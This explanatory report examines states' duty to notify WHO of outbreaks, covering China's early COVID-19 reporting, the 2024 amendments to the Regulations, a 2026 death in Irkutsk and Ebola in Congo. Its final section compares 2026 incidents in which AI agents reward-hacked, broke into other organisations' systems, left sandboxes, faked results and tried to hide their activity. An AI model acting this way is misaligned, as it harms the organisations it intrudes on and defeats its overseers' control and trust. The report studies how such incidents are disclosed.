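In April 2020 the government of Taiwan, which is not a WHO member, accused WHO of ignoring an emailed warning that the disease spread between people. It then published the email, which mentioned at least seven cases of atypical pneumonia and said the patients had been isolated for treatment. Taiwan argued that any health professional would understand from the isolation that the disease might be contagious. WHO replied that the email had not mentioned transmission between people. Both descriptions are accurate. The email drew on news reports and asked a question, so it gave WHO little information that the ProMED post did not.

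WHO asked China for information on 1 January and again on 2 January. On 3 January its regional office formally requested verification under Article 10. The same day, China's health ministry, the National Health Commission, briefed WHO's China office on 44 cases. WHO posted about the cluster on Twitter on 4 January and alerted all governments on 5 January.

For several months, WHO's account obscured this sequence. WHO (2020) began its first timeline, published in April, by stating that Wuhan's health commission had "reported" a cluster on 31 December, without specifying to whom. At a press conference on 20 April, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus attributed the first report to China, according to Newshub's *Coronavirus* (2020). In May, WHO's regional office (2020) described finding the news on the commission's website. In a replacement timeline published at the end of June, WHO (2020)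 explained that its China office had picked up the bulletin.

Some medical papers still repeat the earlier version. For example, *Lessons Learnt From the COVID-19 Pandemic* says Chinese officials informed WHO within a week of identifying the first cases. The difference matters legally because a state does not notify WHO by publishing news for its own residents.

### Nine days with the genome

The genetic sequence of a virus lets laboratories elsewhere build a test for it. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced nearly all of the new virus by 2 January. By 5 January, two other government laboratories and a team in Shanghai led by Zhang Yongzhen had done the same. Zhang warned the National Health Commission that the virus was "likely infectious".

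The commission had meanwhile issued a confidential notice that barred laboratories from publishing anything about the virus without permission. Its officials later said they wanted to prevent an accidental release of the virus and have four state laboratories confirm the result. Both aims are sensible for a dangerous unknown virus, but the commission could have had the sequence checked without hiding it from WHO.

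Zhang's team published its sequence on a website for virologists on 11 January, nine days after the Wuhan institute had obtained its own. The government laboratories released theirs the next day. Shanghai's health authorities then ordered Zhang's laboratory to close for "rectification".

A state institute may have had the sequence even earlier. Documents that the US health department gave to Congress, made public in January 2024, show that a researcher in Beijing submitted a nearly complete sequence to GenBank, an American database, on 28 December. She did not answer GenBank's request for technical details, and GenBank never published the entry. Her submission is evidence against a plan for complete secrecy in December, but it also suggests that a national institute knew of a new coronavirus before Wuhan issued its first notice.

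The delay affected scientists in Thailand, who had found a coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. Thailand confirmed the case on 13 January, two days after Zhang's team published a sequence.

### What officials knew by 14 January

China's official case count barely moved in the first half of January. It was 44 in the briefing of 3 January and 41 confirmed cases on 14 January, then rose to 198 by 19 January. The legislatures of Wuhan and its province, Hubei, held their annual meetings between 6 and 17 January. The timing recalls Beijing's silence during the National People's Congress in 2003.

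The flat count also has innocent explanations. Laboratories had no test for the virus until about 10 January, and doctors at first looked mainly for patients linked to the market. The Associated Press's *China Confronts COVID 19* (2021), a collection of its investigations, also reports that secret deals with favoured companies severely limited China's capacity to test. Favouritism can therefore cause a government to miss cases even if it never ordered anyone to hide them.

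Internal documents make China's delay after 14 January harder to explain innocently. By then, top officials had privately concluded that they were probably facing a pandemic, according to another Associated Press investigation, summarised in KFF's *Chinese Authorities Knew Of Novel Coronavirus Outbreak 6 Days Before Warning Public*. They did not warn the public until 20 January. In those six days, Wuhan hosted a banquet for tens of thousands of people, and millions began to travel for the Lunar New Year. Later estimates suggest that more than 3,000 people had caught the virus by the time of the warning.

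On 14 January, WHO tweeted that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence" of transmission between people. A WHO official told reporters that day that limited transmission was possible. WHO's regional office reported evidence of limited transmission on 19 January. The next day, Chinese experts confirmed on national television that the virus was passing between people and had infected health workers. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January.

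WHO's Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January and split evenly on whether the outbreak was a PHEIC. Several members thought they had too little information to choose between an emergency and no emergency, the only two options the Regulations offered. The committee met again on 30 January and recommended declaring an emergency, which Tedros did. By then there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China.

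### Public praise and private frustration

WHO praised China's openness throughout January. After meeting President Xi Jinping on 28 January, Tedros tweeted his appreciation of "the transparency authorities have demonstrated" (The China Project, *COVID-19*, 2020).

The Associated Press, however, obtained recordings of WHO's internal meetings. In them, Gauden Galea, WHO's representative in China, told colleagues that his office was getting information 15 minutes before it appeared on Chinese state television. Michael Ryan, who ran WHO's emergencies programme, wanted to push China harder and feared that WHO would be blamed if the outbreak grew. The reporters found that China had delayed detailed patient data for at least two weeks after the genome came out.

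WHO has not confirmed the recordings. Its officials declined to discuss them without audio or transcripts, which the reporters withheld to protect their source. The account fits the Independent Panel's chronology, in which WHO did not receive a "more complete" list of cases until 16 January.

The Associated Press concluded that WHO had praised China to coax more information from it. WHO could have criticised China publicly, as it had criticised Tanzania four months earlier. But the threat of exposure is weak when WHO depends on the state concerned, and it needed China to give it access to patients in Wuhan. Officials also worried that open criticism would anger the government or endanger Chinese scientists.

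### Applying the decision instrument

The table applies the decision instrument's four questions to what Chinese officials or laboratories knew on each date. The questions are whether an event is serious, unusual, likely to spread abroad, or likely to bring travel or trade restrictions. A state must notify WHO if at least two answers are yes. The answers in the table are judgements made with hindsight.

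| Date | What they knew | Likely yes answers | Must China notify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 December | A few severe cases, and one company's finding of a virus like SARS | Unusual; perhaps serious | Arguable |
| 30 December | A cluster of unexplained pneumonia linked to one market | Unusual; serious | Probably |
| 1 January | 27 cases; Taiwan and Hong Kong plan to screen travellers | Unusual; serious; perhaps restrictions | Yes |
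| 5 January | A new coronavirus, sequenced by several laboratories and probably infectious | All four | Yes |
| 13 January | A confirmed case in Thailand | All four | Yes |

The outbreak could have met the test for notifying WHO before China knew whether the virus spread between people. Transmission between people matters mainly for the question about international spread, and answering yes to two of the other questions was enough to require notification. So uncertainty about transmission explains why China was slow to warn the public, but it does not excuse a failure to notify WHO.

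On 30 December, doctors passed around a commercial laboratory's report that had identified "SARS coronavirus". If officials had accepted that result, they would have had to notify WHO at once, because a single case of SARS requires it. The virus turned out to be a relative of the SARS virus, so the automatic duty probably did not apply, but the report was a strong reason to hurry.

### Was the first report late?

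Lawrence Gostin, a specialist in global health law at Georgetown University, told BBC News (2021) that the outbreak was reportable and that the failure to report it "clearly was a violation". WHO had received no official notification by 1 January and had to ask China about news it had already found online.

The Chinese government has a reasonable reply on this point. In its June 2020 white paper, it points out that Wuhan announced the outbreak on 31 December and that China updated WHO regularly from 3 January. Xi has said that China always provided information "in a most timely fashion". Ryan gave China some support in July 2020, when he told reporters that China had replied as soon as WHO asked it to verify the reports.

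Both positions depend on when the time limit started to run. The National Health Commission knew of the outbreak by 31 December, when it sent a team to Wuhan. If it had 48 hours to assess the event and another 24 to notify WHO, its deadline was 3 January, the day it briefed WHO. If the cluster was so plainly unusual that the assessment needed no time, the deadline was 1 January. If Wuhan's officials should have passed on the company's warning of 27 December at once, the same three days would have ended on 30 December, before WHO had heard anything.

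Whether China met the 24-hour deadline for answering a verification request is just as uncertain. China met the deadline if the period began with the formal request of 3 January. If WHO's message of 1 January counts as a request, China probably missed the deadline, since WHO's timeline shows no reply until 3 January.

A late notification would have done little harm here, because WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December anyway. China was also faster than usual. If the outbreak began around 12 December, as the multidisciplinary review suggests, it became public after about 19 days. The median in Kluberg and colleagues' sample of outbreaks was 32 days, and China had taken 87 days to report SARS to WHO. But the leak of Wuhan's notices partly explains that speed. The city published its bulletin only after the press had reported the story, and nobody knows whether it would have done so otherwise.

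### The duty to keep WHO informed

Gostin's objection concerns the first report, but the case against China is stronger under the second part of Article 6, which requires a state to keep WHO informed after that report. By 5 January several laboratories had the virus's genome sequence, and one scientist had warned that the virus was probably infectious. WHO did not get the sequence until 11 or 12 January. If the reports about 14 January are right, the government also knew that the danger was much greater than its public statements implied.

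China could answer that Article 6 does not mention genetic sequences and that no article sets a deadline in hours for follow-up data. It could add that the duty to keep reporting applies only after a state has notified WHO, whereas China had provided its information in reply to a request. Accepting this third argument would reward states for never notifying WHO, so it has less force than the first two. In the leaked recordings, WHO officials complained that China was stalling while technically meeting its obligations. A government can avoid a clear breach without giving WHO the information it needs.

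The Independent Panel chose not to assign blame. Its companion report, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), concluded that case information had not been available quickly enough and that some of the Regulations' requirements for sharing it were "too vague". The main report called the Regulations conservative and said they held back rapid action. The Panel also thought WHO could have advised countries to assume the virus was spreading between people until evidence showed otherwise.

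Members of the Panel's secretariat then helped write a paper for the medical journal The Lancet, comparing the chronology with each legal obligation. The paper's lead author, Sudhvir Singh, said in the Panel's *Analysis of COVID-19 Chronology Points to Need for Urgent IHR reforms* (2021) that the comparison showed where the duties "are not precise enough". This weakens any claim that China broke a clear deadline, but it does not show that China complied.

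The Panel's independence had limits, since one of its 13 members was Zhong Nanshan, the Chinese doctor who had confirmed on television that the virus was spreading between people. The Chinese government still objected to the Panel's interim findings, which criticised China's early response. It called for "objective, fair, comprehensive and balanced" assessments and described its own measures as a major contribution to the world, according to Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*. The Lancet Commission, a separate group convened by the journal, was blunter than the Panel. Its report, *The Lancet Commission on lessons for the future*, put the lack of timely notification first in its list of failures of international cooperation.

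### Local suppression and its limits as an excuse

Many accounts place the main failure inside China, between doctors and local officials, and treat WHO's deadline as secondary. *Overcoming COVID-19 in China despite shortcomings of the public health system* describes most official activity before 20 January as "confidential and not transparent", but credits the national authorities with starting to investigate the virus and notifying other regions. On 27 January, Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said on state television that the city had not released information in time, and that a local government needed authorisation to disclose such information.

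His remark shifts some responsibility to the central government, whose confidential notice had also silenced the laboratories. The national authorities heard of COVID-19 much sooner than they had of SARS, because hospitals could report cases through the new system and Wuhan's notices became public within hours. By early January, the central government had most of the important facts and decided what to release. Local concealment therefore explains part of the delay in December but less of what happened afterwards.

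It is also a weak legal defence. International law generally treats the acts of a city's officials as acts of the state, and the Regulations required local health offices to report urgent events to the national level immediately. But the 24-hour limit for notification starts when the event is assessed, which is normally a national task. If a city withholds its evidence, the state may have broken its duty to maintain a working reporting system without missing the notification deadline.

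### What earlier action might have been worth

The outbreak grew by a factor of 100 to 200 between 2 and 30 January, according to later data from China's disease-control agency cited by the Associated Press. At that rate, cases doubled about every four days and more than tripled with each week of delay.

In a 2020 Nature paper, Shengjie Lai and colleagues at the University of Southampton modelled the effect of acting sooner. They used mobile phone travel data to simulate the virus's spread between Chinese cities, with China's control measures starting on earlier dates. These measures combined limits on travel between cities, faster detection and isolation of patients, and restrictions on daily contact. The table compares their median estimates of cases in mainland China up to the end of February with a simple calculation that assumes only a four-day doubling time.

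| Measures start | Fewer cases, Lai and colleagues | Fewer cases, simple doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 66% | 70% |
| Two weeks earlier | 86% | 91% |
| Three weeks earlier | 95% | 97% |

The close match shows that most of the benefit comes from exponential growth and depends little on the model's details. Lai and colleagues' more doubtful assumption is that the government would have imposed the same measures, and that people would have followed them equally well, when far fewer patients were ill. Three weeks before Wuhan's lockdown on 23 January was 2 January, when China knew of about 44 cases, and few governments would close a city of 11 million on that evidence.

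One week earlier means 16 January, two days after officials had reportedly recognised the danger, so the 66% estimate is the most relevant to the silence of mid-January. But the estimate is for earlier control measures, and a faster report to WHO would have produced that benefit only if somebody had acted on it.

Other governments' behaviour gives reason to doubt that they would have acted on an earlier report. Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced plans to screen travellers by 1 January, based only on the previous day's information. Most other countries did little even after WHO declared an emergency, and the Independent Panel called February 2020 a "lost month". The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, a research organisation, argues that the news of 31 December gave governments enough to act on. It also thinks the pandemic was probably not preventable, because the virus spread so easily without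 being noticed. People with COVID-19 could infect others before they felt ill, whereas SARS patients were most infectious when they were sickest.

The foundation is persuasive about other governments' failures but goes too far in treating the early news as enough to act on. A notice of 27 pneumonia cases did not reveal that hospital staff were falling ill or that the virus was passing between people. Those facts would have given a cautious health ministry a better case for spending money and closing borders.

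### Why no state brought a claim

No government has taken China to an international court or tribunal over its reporting. Under the Regulations, a dispute could go to arbitration only if China agreed. China does not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. Some lawyers proposed using an article in WHO's constitution that sends disputes about the constitution to that court, but a claimant would first have to show that a dispute about late outbreak reports is also a dispute about the constitution.

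A claimant would then have to prove how much of its loss came from the delay. Most of the governments with the heaviest losses had also wasted weeks after the warning, and China would have used that in its defence. They may also have feared setting a precedent that could be used against them if the next new virus appeared on their own territory. Governments have seldom explained why they did not sue, so these motives are inferences.

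Countries that confronted China also risked retaliation. In April 2020, Australia called for an independent inquiry into the pandemic's origins. In May, China imposed tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley. China attributed the tariffs to unfair pricing, but Australian exporters had reason to suspect that they were linked to the call for an inquiry. Also in May, the World Health Assembly agreed on an "impartial, independent and comprehensive" review, which even China could support because it was not a trial of China's conduct.

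The state of Missouri sued China in US federal court. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that sovereign immunity, which shields governments from most lawsuits in other countries' courts, barred nearly all of Missouri's claims, including those about concealing the outbreak. The court let Missouri pursue only the claim that China had hoarded protective equipment. China did not defend the case, and in March 2025 a judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion. The judgment was not based on the duty to notify WHO.

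### The missing data on the origin

China has also withheld data that could help show where the virus came from. The Chinese government froze meaningful research into the virus's origins in the first weeks of the outbreak, according to an Associated Press investigation (ABC News, *Takeaways from AP report on how the search for the coronavirus origins turned toxic*). When an international team visited Wuhan in early 2021, it asked for the individual records of 174 people who had fallen ill in December 2019 but received only summaries. In 2023, Chinese scientists put genetic data from the Huanan market in a shared database but soon removed them. Tedros said China should have shared those data three years earlier.

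WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported in June 2025 that it still lacked information it had requested from China, including hundreds of virus sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and records of research and safety at the city's laboratories. The group found that most of the available evidence pointed to animals as the source, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident without the information about the laboratories. In a white paper published in April 2025, China maintained that it had shared its findings openly and that the search for the virus's origin should move to other countries, particularly the United States.

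Article 7 requires states to share information about unusual events. This duty arguably covers the early patients' records and sequences, which bear directly on how the outbreak began. It is less clear that the duty still applies years later, when the information can no longer serve as a warning. WHO had no power to inspect, so it could only repeat its requests.

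## What has changed in the duty to report since COVID-19?

The early weeks of COVID-19 exposed two gaps in the 2005 Regulations. A government could take as long as it liked to assess an outbreak, and it had no deadline for sharing follow-up data such as genetic sequences. WHO's member states amended the Regulations in June 2024 but left both gaps open. The amendments added a higher level of alarm, a new national office and a committee on implementation. The state still decides whether an event is notifiable, and its 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO still starts only after it has assessed the event.

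### What governments proposed and what they adopted

Governments sent WHO more than 300 proposed changes, and a working group of member states negotiated over them for about a year and a half. The United States submitted the first package in January 2022, aimed at late reporting. Several other governments, including Russia's, wanted a similar limit on the time for assessment.

| Subject | Proposal | Text adopted in June 2024 |
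|---|---|---|
| Assessing an event | A 48-hour limit in Article 6 | No limit in Article 6; Annex 1 still lists 48 hours as a capacity to build |
| Follow-up data | A duty to share genetic sequences | Article 6 does not name them |
| Reports from unofficial sources | WHO may act without first consulting the state | WHO must still consult the state and seek verification |
| State that declines WHO's help | After 48 hours WHO must tell other states what it knows | WHO must still weigh the size of the risk and the state's views |
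| Levels of alarm | An intermediate alert below a PHEIC | A "pandemic emergency" above it |
| Compliance | A committee that could press states for information | A committee that can only advise and assist |

The loss of the 48-hour limit on assessment probably mattered less than it seems. In the Wuhan outbreak, the limit would probably have given China until 3 January 2020, the day it briefed WHO anyway. A fixed limit would have settled the argument over whether China was late, but it would not have produced the warning much sooner. The sequences and patient data that China held back for the next two weeks mattered more, and a limit on assessment would not have covered them.

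The failed proposals on WHO's own powers might have mattered more. In January 2020 WHO's officials complained in private and praised China in public, partly because they needed its cooperation. A rule requiring WHO to pass on what it knew after 48 hours would have removed their discretion, and they could have told Beijing so. But it might also have made some governments more reluctant to tell WHO anything in confidence.

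The governments worked by consensus, so any determined group had a good chance of blocking a stricter duty. Poorer countries had worried in 2005 about promising surveillance they could not pay for, and a tighter deadline would have revived that worry.

### The pandemic emergency and the new offices

A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease and meeting four further conditions. The disease must be spreading widely within and between several states, or be at high risk of doing so. It must be overwhelming their health systems, or be likely to. It must be causing or threatening substantial social and economic disruption. It must also require rapid and fair international action involving whole governments and societies. The Director-General decides whether these conditions are met, as with any PHEIC.

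The new level in the 2024 text gives the Director-General a stronger term for a disaster that is already visible. Early in an outbreak, the choice is still between an emergency and no emergency, the same choice that split the Emergency Committee in January 2020.

Each state must also name a National IHR Authority to coordinate how it carries out the Regulations. The Focal Point still sends notifications, and one office may do both jobs. An authority with some standing in government could get hospitals, ports and the army to share their figures, which China's health ministry could not do in 2003. But the Authority has no right to notify WHO if its government objects.

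All States Parties sit on the implementation committee, which meets at least once every two years. Its mandate does not allow it to punish anyone. It can discuss why states report late and help them improve, but it cannot rule that a particular state broke Article 6.

The amendments do more about aid. They set up a mechanism to help developing countries find money for surveillance, and they require WHO to help states get vaccines, tests and medicines once the Director-General has declared an emergency. But in the inequality between reporting and hiding, A is the aid a state gets by reporting. Aid that depends on need or on a later declaration reaches slow reporters as well as quick ones. The meningitis vaccine scheme worked better because countries had to report cases to get the vaccine.

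### Two versions of the Regulations

The amendments took effect for most states on 19 September 2025, a year after WHO formally sent them out. Governments had ten months to object. On 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that the United States rejected them. They argued that the amendments threatened American sovereignty and would let WHO influence domestic health policy. WHO's recommendations are still not binding under the amended text, so WHO cannot order a lockdown. Italy and Israel also rejected the amendments.

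Despite the rejection, the United States is still bound by the Regulations, except for some recent amendments, KJZZ reports. If a new virus appeared in Texas, the country would therefore still have to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event.

It is less clear whether the United States is still a member of WHO. President Trump gave notice in January 2025, and his administration considers the withdrawal to have taken effect on 22 January 2026. WHO's constitution has no clause on leaving, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice if the country had paid its dues for the current financial year. The United States gave notice but left more than $200 million unpaid. On a strict reading, it has not met its own condition. The administration's supporters reply that no one can hold a state in an organisation against its will.

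The dispute matters less for outbreak reports than for money and influence, because a state can be bound by the Regulations without belonging to WHO, as the Holy See and Liechtenstein are. But the government that had pushed hardest for faster reporting no longer funds WHO, which receives the reports, and has opted out of the text it helped to start.

### The missing annex to the Pandemic Agreement

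Member states negotiated a separate treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, alongside the amendments, and the World Health Assembly adopted it in May 2025. It leaves outbreak notification to the Regulations, but it bears on reporting mainly through a planned exchange in which countries would share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, drug companies that joined the scheme would set aside 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests for WHO to distribute during a pandemic emergency, at least half of that share as a donation.

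That is the closest thing in the new rules to a reward for openness, and it would cover the sort of data that China withheld for nine days. But WHO would distribute the products according to need, so a country that shared a virus would not necessarily get the vaccine first.

None of this is in force. States cannot sign the Agreement until the Assembly has adopted an annex setting out the details. Governments were supposed to have the annex ready for the Assembly of May 2026, but the talks stalled.

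### A death in Irkutsk

The amended Regulations had been in force for about a year when a death in Siberia tested them. Daria Shipilova, a technician at the Anti-Plague Research Institute in Irkutsk, entered hospital in the nearby town of Shelekhov on 29 September 2026 and died on 2 October. Her death set off rumours of a laboratory leak.

Russian officials were the first to raise the possibility of something worse than pneumonia. On the evening of 1 October, the hospital closed its inpatient department over a suspected "especially dangerous infection", according to local press reports collected in Tatar-inform's *В Роспотребнадзоре прокомментировали болезнь сотрудницы противочумного института*. The next day the regional governor, Igor Kobzev, announced that doctors had found a dangerous infectious disease in a resident. The head of neighbouring Buryatia wrote that the woman might have died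 of plague, and that the source of infection had nothing to do with his republic. Rumours spread on social media that she had dropped a test tube of live bacteria.

By 4 October the official account had changed. Rospotrebnadzor, Russia's public health watchdog, called the illness pneumonia of unknown cause and said tests had found no microorganisms connected with her work. It also denied there had been an accident.

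WHO followed up the media reports on 3 October under Articles 9 and 10, according to its statement in Mint's *Russia lab worker dies of 'severe pneumonia', sparking plague scare; dozens quarantined* (2026). Russia formally answered on 6 October that Irkutsk had no plague and that the dead woman's contacts had tested negative.

### Did Russia have to notify WHO?

A state that suspects pneumonic plague must assess the event using the four questions of the decision instrument, and must notify if at least two answers are yes. The same applies to a worrying event of unknown cause, so Russia had to assess the event even without a diagnosis of plague. The answers below are judgements.

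| Question | On 2 October | On 6 October |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact serious? | Probably: one death, a closed hospital department and official talk of a dangerous infection | Doubtful: about 200 contacts and no linked case |
| Is the event unusual? | Yes: a young worker at a plague institute, dead of an unidentified illness | Yes: the cause was still unknown |
| Could it spread abroad? | Unclear | Unlikely |
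| Could it bring restrictions? | Perhaps: a plague scare closed borders to India in 1994 | Probably: foreign governments were asking questions |

The second question is the easiest to answer, because the prompts attached to the flowchart treat an unknown agent as a sign that an event is unusual. The prompts for the fourth question include whether similar events have led to restrictions in the past and whether foreign officials or international media have asked for information. Foreign officials had plainly done so by 6 October. Mongolia sought clarification from the institute on 5 October, as Il Foglio's *The plague denied by Moscow. A second case and sealed borders* (2026) recounts, and Rubio was saying that Washington was following events "hour by hour".

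So Russia probably should have notified WHO on 2 or 3 October, when its officials thought they might be dealing with plague. The case for notifying on 6 October is weaker, although the unknown cause and the attention abroad could still count as two yes answers.

Russia says it had nothing to notify because its tests found no plague, its inspectors found no accident, and nobody else was ill. It also says that it did report. VSE42's *Смерть лаборантки напугала Сибирь* says Rospotrebnadzor told the Russian press that it had sent WHO information in accordance with the Regulations. However, Russia sent that information in reply to a request from WHO, which is not the same as a notification.

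The critics' argument does not depend on whether she had plague. Alexandra Phelan of Johns Hopkins University told the US broadcaster NPR, in a story that KJZZ carried, that WHO receives thousands of notifications a year and most come to nothing. If Russia had notified WHO on 2 October and withdrawn the alarm on 6 October, it would have been using the system as intended. Notification is meant to give early warning, and a state that waits for test results before deciding whether to notify defeats that purpose.

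The rejected 48-hour limit would have helped only a little. If the 48 hours had started when the hospital department closed, Russia would have had to finish its assessment by the evening of 3 October and send any notification by the evening of 4 October. But the state would still have answered the four questions itself. On 4 October Rospotrebnadzor was already describing the case as an unexplained pneumonia with no link to the institute's microbes, and the government could have used that as its assessment.

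### Was Russia's reply late?

Article 10 gave Russia 24 hours to reply to WHO and share what it knew. Russia took three days to reply formally, which Phelan considered late.

However, before denying any plague cases, Moscow told WHO that it was investigating whether pneumonic plague had caused the death, as The Korea Times' *Russia tells WHO there are no plague cases in Siberian city* (2026) reports. If that message arrived by 4 October, Russia met the deadline for a first reply. But it would still have owed WHO the information it had, and by then its regional health office was announcing negative test results to the local press.

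The message also makes it less likely that Russia tried to hide the suspicion of plague from WHO altogether. It suggests that the government acknowledged the suspicion when asked, then closed the subject without explaining what had replaced it.

Russia's answer of 6 October said that its tests had found no dangerous pathogens in the dead woman's contacts, but left out whether she herself had plague. Reporters could not establish that day whether Russia had tested her or could rule plague out. WHO asked what tests the laboratories had run on her, which pathogen had prompted the quarantine, what material she had worked with and whether she had been vaccinated. It also offered help with plague and laboratory safety. NDTV's *WHO Seeks More Information From Russia On Irkutsk Lab Worker's Death* reports that Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus said on 7 October that WHO could not make a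 full risk assessment without the missing information. VSE42's article the next day nonetheless claimed that WHO had confirmed that the case posed no public health risk.

Russia also said it had finished monitoring all the contacts, which is open to doubt. It said so in a note dated four days after her death, quoted in The Korea Times' *What to know about fears of pneumonic plague in Russia* (2026). Plague can take up to seven days to cause symptoms, so someone infected by her on the day she died might not yet have fallen ill.

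### What came out afterwards

WHO published its findings on 10 October in *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026). By then Russia had told WHO that laboratories had tested the woman and her contacts, and that the tests for high-threat pathogens were negative. Russia reported no linked cases and no accident, and WHO had found no evidence of continuing spread. Any contact she had infected with plague would probably have shown symptoms by then, so the lack of reported cases is fair evidence against an outbreak, though all the evidence came from the Russian authorities.

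None of it explains why she died. WHO said it could not exclude a laboratory-acquired infection, according to NDTV's *WHO's Latest Russia Update*, and suggested that reference laboratories could run confirmatory tests. It advised against travel or trade restrictions. About the closest it came to a rebuke was reminding governments to follow the procedures for notification and consultation.

The unofficial sources were less reliable about the details than about the death itself. Within days, there were reports that a second employee had pneumonia. Swissinfo's *WHO seeks details from Russia on deaths at plague control institute* reports that a WHO expert, Abdirahman Mahamud, told reporters WHO had checked the report and considered it credible. WHO later traced the story to two tabloids, one British and one Serbian, which had cited unspecified reports in Russia. Russia denied that there was a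 second case, and ABC News' *Mystery surrounds young worker's death at Russia lab studying severe diseases* (2026) reports no confirmation of one. Such rumours can spread when a government releases little information, and each false one makes the government's denials easier to believe.

By the end of October, WHO had asked Russia for more information five times and received the same answer each time, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation relayed in UNN's *The Russian Federation refused to disclose data to the WHO* (2026). The Journal also found that inspectors had warned the institute about safety for years, and that the defence ministry had paid for new equipment in one of its laboratories. UNN, a Ukrainian agency, states as fact that the technician caught her illness at the institute, but nobody has established this. The institute's poor safety record makes an accident more likely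 but doesn't show that one happened.

The defence connection suggests a motive for silence that has little to do with trade. In April 2025, Russia fully answered a similar question from WHO, about patients in and around Moscow who were coughing up blood. It supplied a laboratory-confirmed diagnosis of a common bacterial pneumonia in five people, and a WHO official praised its surveillance in China Daily (2025). In 2026, by contrast, its laboratories may have failed to find a cause, which happens often with pneumonia, or they may have found something the government did not want to discuss, and the public evidence is consistent with either explanation.

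Irkutsk also shows that exposure achieves little once everyone knows that something has happened. In the inequality, p was close to 1 for the death, because Telegram channels, a governor and a neighbouring leader made it public within a day. For the cause of death, p may be close to zero, since the samples and records are in Russian hands. WHO was in the same position in 2019, when it could publicise Tanzania's refusal but could not test the blood.

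Russia faced some consequences for its silence. Kazakhstan stopped admitting travellers with a fever, and Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan tightened their border health controls. Fakti.bg's *Pneumonia death in Russia exposes weaknesses in health regulations* reports a warning from Roojin Habibi, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, that incomplete information could lead other states to take hasty measures, including border closures. The measures governments took were mild and did not get WHO a diagnosis. Rubio, who had announced the American rejection of the amendments, said that Moscow should share more information. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2026) lists no second notice on the case through 20 November.

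### Ebola in Congo: late detection

The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak in May 2026, and the argument there was over why nobody had recognised the disease earlier. Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the Zaire species behind most of the country's epidemics, caused the outbreak. Some widely used rapid tests detect only the Zaire species, so a patient infected with Bundibugyo virus can test negative for Ebola.

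The world first heard of the outbreak through WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* for 16 May, which already covered both Congo and Uganda. This was worse than anything known to have followed from Irkutsk, and it did not require anyone to hide a case.

The Regulations barely address a government in that position. States must assess Ebola with the same four questions as plague, and for an outbreak near a border the answer to at least two of them is yes, which requires the state to notify WHO. But Article 6 sets no time limit for detecting an outbreak. If a virus spreads for weeks while doctors treat the patients for malaria, the state can still notify WHO on time once a laboratory has identified it. The Regulations do require states to build up their surveillance, but a country at war and short of money will struggle to comply.

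After the declaration, WHO published updates about every two weeks from July, and Kenya confirmed its first imported case in early October, according to *Suspected Cases of Pneumonia in Russia* (Patnaik, 2026). By 23 October, WHO's notices also covered Nigeria.

Russia had traced about 200 contacts within days and run more than 5,500 tests, so a shortage of laboratories does not explain why WHO lacked information from there. Congo needed tests that could detect the right virus and clinics that would send in samples. A 48-hour limit on assessment would not have helped Congo's first patients, because the 48 hours could not have started until somebody suspected Ebola.

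## How did the AI incidents of 2026 come to light?

In 2026 several AI developers (the companies that build and run AI systems) discovered that their systems had entered other organisations' computers without permission. Some of these AI incidents became public within days and others only after months. (An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or escapes its authorised limits.) As with an outbreak, a delay can mean that the developer failed to detect the event, investigated it slowly or chose not to tell anyone.

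Most of the incidents involved AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, so that they can work through a long task without a person directing each step. Developers train agents by rewarding good results, and often test them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that restrict what an agent can reach. An agent can exceed its limits when the permitted methods fail and a forbidden one works, which developers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an example in which agents attacked another company without any human telling them to. One cybersecurity test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the attack. Some agents also tried to hide their activity.

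### Six incidents compared

The table shows the number of days from each event to its first disclosure, whether to the public or to the organisation affected. It gives a range where only the month of the event or the disclosure is known.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who revealed it | Days to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July | 5 (Hugging Face); 10 (OpenAI) |
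| OpenAI agent opens non-public Medicare files | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | OpenAI told the agency on 10 September | 83 |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | From May 2026 | Reportedly weeks before 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September | 96–126 |
| OpenAI model uploads a file during a test | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | OpenAI, 16 September 2026 | 320–350 |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April 2026 | Unclear | Anthropic, 30 July | 91–120 |
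| Google incident | May 2026 | Unclear | The press, then Google, in September | 93–152 |

These are mostly company disclosures of contained events. OpenAI shut down the models behind the Hugging Face attack within days of tracing it, although it found one more version still running on 29 July. That is very different from a rogue AI that people cannot readily stop, and no government was hiding such an AI. The sample is therefore evidence of how companies behave when an incident is embarrassing but manageable.

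OpenAI accounts for four of the six rows, but this does not prove that its agents misbehave more than other companies' agents, because a company that searches harder will find more incidents. After the July attack, OpenAI began reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. By October it had told over 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 cases across major developers in which agents acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

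### The attack on Hugging Face

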